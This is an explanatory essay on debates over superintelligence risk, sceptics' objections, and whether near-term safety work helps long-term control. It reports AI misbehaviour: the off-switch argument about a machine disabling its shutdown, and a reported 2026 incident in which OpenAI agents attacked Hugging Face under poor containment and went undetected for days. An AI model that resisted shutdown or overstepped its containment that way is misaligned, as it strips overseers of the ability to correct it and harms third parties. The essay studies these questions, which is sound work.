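# Expert and public opinion on superintelligence, and whether near-term safety work helps with long-term control

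## What the two disputes are about

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The dispute over whether people will ever build one, and whether they could keep control of it, became public in the mid-2010s, after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Many AI researchers and officials judged the prospect remote, impossible or a distraction from problems they already had. Other researchers disputed the reasoning and survey data behind that judgement. A second dispute, during the same period, was over whether work on the safety of present systems also helps people control far more capable ones. This affects how much the first dispute matters in practice, because if today's safety work does help, sceptics and people worried about superintelligence can fund much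 of the same research despite their disagreement about the risk.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence is older than the book. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would excel. He left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects and perform far worse than a single person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation.

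Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, so a program that only plays chess, however well, is not AGI. Surveys often use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead, which refers to human-level AI but has no single definition across surveys.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop an AI system whose actions matter. At the extreme, it would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

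Near-term safety work is research and engineering aimed at failures of AI systems that exist now or that people expect within a few years. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's writing, describes a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic. Investigators trace the crash to an error of judgement by the AI driving it. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for better engineering. The accident is terrible for those on the road, but people can correct the fault in later trucks.

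The long-term control problem is how to ensure that AI systems more capable than people stay aligned with human intentions and open to correction. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) illustrates it with a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery did what he specified, but he had specified the wrong thing. He could have stopped the line had he known, but people might not be able to stop a system more capable than they are.

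Transfer is the degree to which methods, knowledge, people or institutions built for near-term safety remain useful for the long-term control problem. For example, a method for explaining a model's decisions might fail on a much stronger model, but the team that developed it and the regulator that learned to ask for it could still be valuable.

### Bostrom's argument

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review of Bostrom's book, sets out the main steps of its argument. Bostrom defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so more or less any level of it can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. The instrumental convergence thesis is that, whatever its final goal, an agent will usually get further towards it by surviving, keeping the goal unchanged, improving its own thinking and technology, and acquiring resources.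 Designers also find it hard to write down what people want. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, a system told to keep humans "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. People can switch off an ordinary machine with a bad objective and repair it, but a superintelligent agent could foresee the attempt and take precautions, since being off would defeat its goal. *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of an agent that maximises the number of paperclips and might eliminate humans both to prevent a shutdown and to use their atoms. If one project also pulled far ahead of all the others, a possibility that Bostrom took seriously and the economist Robin Hanson disputed, nobody else would be able to undo the result. A very capable system pursuing a badly specified objective may therefore cause harm that no one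 can reverse.

Bostrom claims that most final goals would end in the destruction of humanity, even without malice, if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and whether the AI systems people build will meet it is a separate question.

Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence rests on how hard the control problem is and how long a solution might take, not on a predicted arrival date. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near or that anyone could predict its timing with precision. Asked in the 2014 interview how long remained, he answered "Nobody knows" and recommended spreading probability over a wide range of dates. He had been bolder in a 1998 paper, which outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Brundage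 complained that newspaper rebuttals kept pointing to the limitations of existing AI, which does not answer the argument if the work needs decades and may have decades.

### From Wiener to the AAAI panel

Bostrom was reworking a concern nearly as old as AI. Wiener disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always correct it. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. His main worry was that a machine might act so fast that people understood what it was doing only after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signal that he is falling. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has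 started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Unlike Wiener's, the argument of the statistician I. J. Good depended on a machine cleverer than its makers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. In the best-known passage, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep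 it under control. The paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

That last remark matters for the second dispute. Wiener's problem arises with any fast machine that follows its instructions literally, including a bottle factory, so work on ordinary machines should teach us something about it. Good's problem arises once machines design other machines, perhaps on principles nobody has thought of yet, and lessons from ordinary machines might then be of little use. This would be a paradigm change, meaning a change in how AI systems are built or used that makes earlier safety problems or solutions irrelevant.

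The profession's first organised answer came in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Under its published terms of reference, the panel was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long term and consider whether researchers needed guidelines. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all invited, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They worked by email and telephone for some months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site that recalled the 1975 meeting molecular biologists held there on recombinant DNA.

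*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panelists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that had studied those ideas suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Yet the panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood. Another subgroup, on shorter-term problems, recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and goals, and on smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control. A third looked at law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous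 system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

The interim report gives no probabilities and no detailed argument for why the panelists were comfortable. It does mention that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, and it contrasts this with 1975, when biologists suddenly had a new power to modify genes. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, co-chair Bart Selman described the mood as favoring careful study but with "no high urgency for immediate action", and recalled a feeling that the warnings came from outside AI and were too alarmist. He said that five years on, sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. So the earlier view of the danger had depended at least partly on how fast AI seemed to be advancing. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced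 the origins of that long-running study to the panel.

### Five questions that people run together

Much of the quarrel since then comes from treating an answer to one of the following questions as an answer to another.

1. Is superintelligence possible?
2. When might it come?
3. Would it be dangerous?
4. Should anyone work on the danger now?
5. Does near-term safety work already cover it?

Someone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible has no reason to worry about it, but anyone else can think it is far off and still consider it a threat. The clearest example is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In 2016 Etzioni, by then a public critic of Bostrom's book, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and Russell chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI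 as a threat to humanity, although Russell did. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat, and that by the same reasoning people should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change more than 25 years away.

They were right about the inference, but the date still matters because it bears on whether to start work now. If superintelligence is a century off, researchers today may know too little about its design to do anything useful, and money spent on the problem can't be spent on something else. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, answered that waiting has its own risk because economic incentives favour speed over safety. They listed research that could begin before the design was known, including whether people could safely confine a powerful AI, whether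 an agent could keep its goals intact while its picture of the world changed, and whether one could extract a coherent set of preferences from inconsistent human behaviour. The first two questions had little to do with the AI products of 2014. The third, inferring what people want from what they do, is closer to a task that ordinary software also faces.

A person may believe that superintelligence is coming and dangerous but see no need for a separate research programme, because they expect engineers who make each generation of systems safe to be prepared for the last one. Another may think superintelligence is a fantasy but do excellent work on verification that turns out to matter for it. The AAAI panel's recommendations are hard to sort into near-term and long-term work. Verifying the behaviour of complex systems came out of the discussion of long-term fears, while explaining a machine's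 goals and returning control to people came from the shorter-term group, but any of the three could fit either category. Long-term work may also help near-term work. Brundage thought Bostrom's ideas were useful for designing less powerful systems even if superintelligence never appears.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Arguments such as Bostrom's can show that an outcome is possible and which assumptions it depends on. They can also expose a bad inference, as with Russell's survey answer. They cannot establish when the outcome would occur, and on their own they are a weak guide to its probability, because a series of plausible steps can still be implausible as a whole.

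Official documents and signed statements show what a body was willing to endorse, which helps explain policy. They are poor evidence of how opinion is distributed in a field, because someone chose the members and the members settled on a text. The 2009 interim report records the general view of 25 invited people, but not how many of them dissented or how strongly.

Surveys are better at measuring the spread of opinion, if enough people answer and the sample is representative. But a survey about timing does not measure opinion about danger, and even a perfect survey of AI researchers would show only what they believe about machines that none of them has seen. Polls of the public are an even weaker guide to what will happen, though they can show what people fear and which policies they would accept.

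Experiments bear most directly on transfer. Researchers can take a safety method that works on one model, apply it to a stronger one and see whether it still works. They can only run this test on existing models, so they have to extrapolate to a system more capable than its overseers. The steadier the trend has been, the better supported that extrapolation is.

The record of deployed systems shows which failures happen outside the laboratory and whether people caught them in time. Wiener recognized the limits of such a record in 1960, when he considered learning machines that might one day control weapons. He wrote that nobody could train them on real nuclear war, because getting enough experience to learn from would probably destroy humanity. He added that the techniques of war would change so much that the experience would be out of date. Both points apply to superintelligence. A long run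 without disaster is weak evidence about systems stronger than any in the record, and a serious incident with a present system shows that a kind of failure can occur, but not that it will get worse as capability grows.

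## The arguments against taking superintelligence seriously, and the replies

Some sceptics of the mid-2010s thought nobody could build a superintelligence, some thought it would be harmless or easy to stop, and some thought only that researchers had better things to do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) later sorted their objections into six groups in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Five of the objections are about priorities, including that superintelligence is too far off, that it will come slowly enough for people to prepare, and that the problems of present AI should come first. Someone can hold all five and still grant that superintelligence is possible and dangerous. Most of the thirteen technical objections deny either that it is possible or that it is dangerous. The technical objections include the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that machines will not protect themselves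 unless someone programs them to, and that people can always turn a machine off.

Yampolskiy is a partisan who compares sceptics to people who deny climate change and dismisses most objections in two or three sentences. But he concedes that the evidence of risk is weaker for superintelligent systems than for existing ones, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. His distinction between objections about priority and objections about feasibility is still useful, since a good answer to one kind does not answer the other.

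### Whether "smarter than human" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made the boldest technical objection. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) called the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He complained that Bostrom and others picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from small animals to geniuses and beyond. Zoologists cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel that remembers the location of several thousand acorns beats any person at that task. Kelly saw a mind as a bundle of abilities that trade off against each other, so a machine built to do everything would do nothing as well as a specialist. He expected AI systems to exceed people in many ways, as calculators already do, but no single system to exceed them in all. He pointed out that after 200 years of industry, no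 single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

In his October 2019 essay *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Stuart Russell agreed with Kelly that nobody can rank all minds in order of intelligence. He also accepted that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of a search engine with that of AlphaGo, the champion Go program. But he denied that this removes the worry about superintelligence. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees still survive because people let them.

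Russell has the stronger argument. Bostrom's definition compares a machine with people field by field, so it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. The trade-off between generality and skill supports Kelly's case less than he supposed, because a general system could be worse than a specialist program in every field and still be better than people in every field. His prediction that nobody will build such a system could still be right, but it is an empirical bet.

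Russell explained how the bet might fail in a conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). A Go player sees the whole board, knows the rules and has a couple of hundred legal moves at a time, whereas a person in the real world sees little of what matters, has to learn the rules, and can move some 600 muscles perhaps ten times a second to carry out plans that last years. AI researchers make progress by removing such restrictions from the problems they can already solve. If they removed all of them without making the system's decisions worse, it would outperform people in the real world. Russell called this conceivable but was careful not to call it plausible.

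Kelly also asked what evidence there is that people are not already at the limit of intelligence, given that every other physical quantity is finite. Yampolskiy answered that a finite limit is no obstacle to superintelligence as long as it lies above the human level. Nobody has given a good reason to put the limit exactly at the human level, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached it with a brain small enough to fit through the birth canal. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton CITP's blog, considers it almost certain that machines will eventually surpass people, though not soon.

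A group with more authority than Kelly came close to calling superintelligence impossible. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report in September 2016, with 17 authors including Oren Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) says there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell believed this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and complained that they gave no argument.

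Russell was right that the AI100 panel gave no argument that superintelligence is impossible, but he made a lot of one hedged sentence about robots in films. The panel's task was to describe AI in a typical North American city by 2030, in eight areas such as transport and health care. When Eric Horvitz presented the study in December 2016, he quoted the panel as finding no cause for concern that AI is an "imminent threat", and Russell did not think it was imminent either. The panel came closest to giving a reason when it observed that AI systems were specialised and that each application needed years of separate research. That was a fair description in 2016, but a single language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible, but it means that specialisation is no longer a reason to think it impossible.

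### Machines that have no drives

Pinker argued that even a very intelligent machine would have no wish to dominate anyone unless its designers gave it one. He thought people who expect otherwise confuse intelligence with dominance, which go together in humans because we evolved by competing for resources and mates. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, made the same argument in a post that Yampolskiy reproduced. LeCun discussed a robot that, when told to fetch coffee, destroys everything in its path and prevents people from switching it off. He thought its builders would have to be extremely talented to make it so effective and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards.

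Both sides agree on much of this. Dafoe and Russell had already written that the danger need not come from a machine that spontaneously becomes conscious and malevolent. The worry is instead instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, including survival, are useful for almost any goal. Pinker offered two counterexamples: an iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. These show that complex systems don't always protect themselves, but the argument doesn't require that they always do. The phone has no goal that being switched off would stop it from achieving. The bee gives up its life when that helps its colony, and a machine that valued its survival only as a means would do the same when that helped its goal.

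Pinker's better objection was that the frightening examples all involve a machine with one crude goal. Even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine, because its designers care about more than speed. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because together they still give the machine a ranking of possible futures, and the designers need that ranking to match what people want. The designers will always leave something out. For example, many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes, but nobody thinks to list the sky's colour among human values.

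He added that when designers leave something out of the objective, an optimiser will typically push it to an extreme. A delivery company might tell a system to minimise time and fuel but say nothing about noise. If a quieter engine uses slightly more fuel, the system will choose the louder one, however small the saving or loud the engine. The company can add noise to the list, but the same thing can happen with anything else it forgot.

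Pinker answered that a system which pursued a single goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent by definition. That seems inconsistent with his earlier statement in the same conversation, where he agreed with Russell that what one wants and how to get it are logically independent. Russell quotes Brooks making a similar argument, that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems this caused people. Russell replied that it might understand those problems perfectly well but have no reason to care about them if the goals people gave it left them out.

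LeCun's point about careless engineers can be tested against how engineers behave. Russell told Pinker about a Facebook exchange in which LeCun said that people would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell gave optimising for clicks as an example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said it was the incorrect objective. So talented engineers had done what LeCun thought only stupid ones would do. They also noticed and changed it, which LeCun could fairly count in his favour, but the software that chose what to show people had no way to anticipate or prevent the change.

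### Switching the machine off

Russell thought "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Alan Turing had raised the idea decades earlier but had little confidence in it. Russell and Bostrom both gave the short reply that a superintelligent machine would anticipate the attempt.

Suppose a machine's only objective is to deliver a cup of coffee, and it can predict the results of its actions. It gives a low rank to futures in which someone switches it off on the way because the coffee never arrives, as in those where it drops the cup, and not because it fears being off. If it has an easy way to make a shutdown less likely, plans that include this step lead to coffee more often, so it will choose one of them. The same reasoning applies to a machine told to calculate digits of pi.

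Let p be the machine's chance of success if people leave it alone, and q the chance that people will stop it if the switch works. With a working switch, its chance of success is p(1 − q). If it disables the switch, its chance is p − c, where c is what it loses by spending time on the switch or by alarming people. Disabling the switch is the better plan whenever pq is greater than c. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, disabling the switch is better as long as c is less than nine percentage points. A clumsy robot that barricades the kitchen door would probably lose more than that, because someone would notice. A more capable one could find ways that people are less likely to notice. The argument therefore has little force for weak machines and gets stronger as machines improve.

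The argument also assumes several things about the machine. It has to pursue a result in the world over time. Its model of the world has to include the fact that people can switch it off, whereas a chess program's model contains only a chessboard. Being switched off has to make the result less likely, which it would not if the job were done or another machine would finish it. The machine needs some way to interfere with the shutdown. Its objective has to be fixed and give no weight to people's ability to stop it.

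Sceptics mostly attack the assumption that a superintelligent machine would have the means to resist being switched off. Russell answered that people can no more switch off such a machine than beat AlphaGo by "putting stones on the right squares". This is true if the machine is better than people at avoiding being switched off, but calling it "superintelligent" assumes that it is. Yampolskiy offered computer viruses as a current example of software that nobody can simply turn off. But a virus survives because copies of it sit on thousands of ordinary computers. A large AI model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so it could run in fewer places.

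Instead of giving machines a fixed objective, Russell proposed building them to be uncertain about what people want. If a person reached for the switch, such a machine would have evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome, and so a reason to let them turn it off. He told Pinker that this design had failure modes too. Human preferences can change, and changing them might be easier for the machine than satisfying them. His reply shows that designers cannot assume a switch will keep working just because they installed one, though it does not show that a controllable machine is impossible.

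A switch is also useless if nobody knows when to press it. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't discover that they were the likely source until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That delay matters even if none of the agents would have resisted being stopped.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument about priorities. He said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*, he allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years and that overpopulation on Mars might one day be a serious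 problem, but said he didn't know how to work productively on either now. People usually quote the comparison only as a remark about dates. Fortune (2016) reported him saying that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

Andrew Ng had technical reasons for thinking superintelligence was far away. Translation systems were trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people, so he concluded that human learning must work very differently. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and that the supply of labelled data limited this kind of learning.

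Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He also thought the Mars comparison was unfair, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were spending heavily on more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Dafoe and Russell answered confident claims about what will never happen with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

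The Rutherford story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but we can't infer from one story chosen with hindsight how often that happens. The asteroid analogy is weak too, because astronomers would know the asteroid's mass and path, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligence would be like, which was Ng's objection. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's list of questions that researchers could begin on early answers him better than the analogy does.

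Events have since weakened Ng's premises more than any argument did. Developers got past the shortage of labelled data by training language models to predict ordinary text, which needs no labels. Ng had said he was excited about learning from unlabelled data, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. Researchers also now have capable models to experiment on, which makes it much harder to argue that there is nothing productive to do.

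### Whether people will have time to correct mistakes

Brooks argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that superintelligence would not take the world by surprise. By the time anyone could build it, people would have lived with many less intelligent machines and adjusted the machines and their surroundings. The argument is strong because it accepts that superintelligence may come and may be dangerous. It only requires that the dangers first appear in forms people survive.

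Kelly argued that progress would be slow because it depends on more than intelligence, and he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds it back. He argued that nobody can cure cancer just by reading everything about cells and thinking hard, because experiments on living cells take months or years, and that a physicist a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider. He also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and they agreed that they had no measure of it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability needs an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took this to mean that the effort was growing exponentially while the results grew linearly.

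Pinker turned the point against Russell, arguing that if the world is too complicated for engineers to test a machine against everything that might happen, it is also too complicated for the machine to plan a flawless takeover. This is a good objection to stories in which every step of the machine's plan works. It is weaker against harms that don't depend on slow experiments, such as an attack on a computer network, which proceeds at the speed of the network.

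Yampolskiy answered that nobody knows how fast progress will be, so people should prepare for the worst case. He compared a sudden jump to superintelligence with global warming of 100 degrees in a week. He also called such a jump likely, without giving an argument. Russell conceded more, saying he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or strongly restrict further development.

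But he doubted that warnings are enough, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, in which the fossil fuel industry is a machine that maximises profit and ignores the damage. People warned of that damage a century ago and everyone now knows that the objective is wrong, yet the industry has still outmanoeuvred everyone else. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the harm. He may well be right, but his explanation doesn't help the gradualist. In his account, the people who could have corrected a slow, well-understood problem didn't, because they were benefiting from it.

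Pinker also trusted engineers to test "the living daylights" out of any system before they gave it control of anything. Russell replied with the example of Intel's Pentium chip. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. A mathematical proof of correctness would have caught the fault, but such a proof covers only what happens inside the chip. For a powerful AI system, engineers would also have to predict its effects on the outside world. So even if Brooks is right about the pace of progress, people may still fail to use the time.

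### Distraction from present harms

Ng thought that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to devote resources to an imaginary threat when they should have been worrying about lost jobs. In a conversation with Russell, Pinker used the idea of a "worry budget" to argue that clever people who think about hypothetical machines are not working on problems that nobody doubts are real, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and Alzheimer's disease.

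Pinker was particularly suspicious of the argument that if extinction is infinitely bad, any probability of it, however tiny, justifies any expense. By that reasoning, he said, people should take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic killer gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. This reply works for Russell because his case rests on what people are building and a specific way it could fail. But Yampolskiy is still open to Pinker's objection, because he answered those who think superintelligence impossible by multiplying "even a tiniest probability" by the infinite value of the universe.

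They also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thought exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy, and he worried that the same would happen with AI. Russell blamed the accidents for the industry's slowdown, noting that it added about a tenth as much net capacity a year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. He thought a safety culture consists of people pointing out how a reactor could fail, and that if they don't do it in time, the public loses the benefits as well. Both accounts could be true, because public fear followed real accidents. They disagree over whether discussing the worst failures in advance prevents accidents or mainly frightens people, and the history of one industry isn't enough to settle that.

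The complaint about distraction also assumes that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other. In *Why Worry?* (2023), the editors of the magazine Asterisk denied this, and said that they worried about privacy, inequality and jobs as well as the end of life on earth. This is evidence only about the editors, but experimenters have since tested whether the same holds for the public. Whether the two problems compete for research money depends on how much of the same work serves both purposes, and the AAAI panel's recommendations suggest at least some overlap.

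### The sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Few prominent sceptics still rely on Kelly's claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, or on the claim that machines have no goals, now that companies sell software agents that pursue tasks for users. Doubts about the technology have mostly narrowed to large language models (LLMs).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has held a version of this view for decades. Pinker recalled that in the late 1980s and 1990s he, Marcus and others argued that neural networks could not reach intelligence by association alone, without some way to manipulate symbols. Marcus still makes that case against LLMs. Some people who worry about superintelligence have shared these doubts. Russell agreed with Pinker in 2020 that deep learning would hit a wall unless researchers brought back older ideas about reasoning and knowledge, but was still reasonably confident of superintelligence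 by the end of the century.

LeCun also rejects LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence, but he still hopes to reach it by another route. He favours systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan how to meet objectives, with safeguards built into those objectives. Such systems would satisfy more of the assumptions behind the off-switch argument than a chatbot does, because they would choose actions by predicting their results. Their safety would then depend on whether the safeguards covered enough of what people care about, which is what he and Russell originally disagreed about.

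The computer scientist Cal Newport stays closest to the older scepticism. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after the Hugging Face attack, he argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger LLMs won't be nearly enough. He called the hope that models will design their own successors a futurist trope from the 1960s.

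A reader commenting beneath the essay objected that AI systems had made rapid progress in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation put the best score at about half of one per cent. Its later report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave a score of 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent only with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. The reader therefore overstated the progress in saying that systems had gone from under 2 per cent to a complete solution within the year. Solving puzzles is also a long way from superintelligence, and Newport could be right that several inventions are missing. But a sceptic now has less reason to be confident that any particular gap will take decades to close.

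Ng and Pinker feared that talk of superintelligence would distract people from real problems or turn them against a useful technology. Newport thinks that belief in superintelligence is already causing harm, because a company that sees itself in a race for humanity's fate will take risks it would otherwise avoid. He blames the Hugging Face attack on this. OpenAI, he writes, took an ordinary kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment. He expects more "cyber mayhem" but not extinction, and unlike Ng and Pinker, he advocates intervention against the companies. Someone who fears extinction could support much of the same intervention for different reasons.

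*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest modern statement of Brooks's gradualism. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly even when inventions come fast. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to do, and they would control that power largely by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. This is the hardest of the current positions to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on AI research stalling.

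The argument from slow adoption is weakest for what developers do inside their own companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an OpenAI experiment, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks could not have protected anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better monitoring and tighter access would have, which is reasonable for present systems. But it is unclear whether those measures would contain a system that is better than its overseers at evading such measures.

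## Government reports and signed statements, 2015 to 2026

In October 2016, a month after the AI100 panel reported, the Obama White House published its own view of superintelligence in a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) deals mostly with matters such as driverless cars, drones, jobs and biased algorithms, and spends less than a page on superintelligence. That passage argues that the government did not need to know whether the fears were justified.

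### The White House forecast

The council saw a "broad chasm" between general AI, its name for AGI, and the specialised programs of the day. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, his chief technology officer, called general AI very unlikely within 20 years. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

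The forecast had weaker support than the word "consensus" suggests. Its footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries away. Elsewhere the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which half of the researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

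The council relied mainly on the history of excessive optimism about AI. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. This is a good reason to distrust promises of general AI soon, but if experts are bad at predicting AI, officials should be less sure of late dates as well as early ones.

The council thought it plausible that machine intelligence would keep increasing gradually after passing the human level, but it considered an intelligence explosion far from certain and perhaps impossible. It was more open to the possibility of superintelligence than the AI100 panel had been.

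### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The council claimed that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It did not set out its reasoning step by step, but the argument seems to need these premises:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. If it starts to come closer, the government will notice in time to change course.
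3. Until then, the best way to prepare for extreme risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems, and to fund some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
4. Those measures are worth their cost even if superintelligence never arrives.
5. The fears would not justify doing anything else yet.

If all five premises are true, the government can choose its policy without deciding who is right about superintelligence. The council never stated the fifth premise, but the argument fails without it, because two people can agree on a list of useful measures while one of them also wants something the other would reject.

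The fourth premise is plainly true of work on present risks. It is less obviously true of long-term research, which someone who considered superintelligence a fantasy would not want to fund. This is presumably why the council wrote "almost". The third premise is a claim about transfer, and researchers still disagree about how far it holds. The first two premises make it safe to wait, so the argument no longer holds if general AI turns out to be near or to arrive without a clear signal.

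The council asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI was approaching, and they suggested three kinds of milestone. Some would look for success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others would look for a single method that replaced several separate ones. Still others would look for progress on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system trained on one task learns related tasks much faster. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

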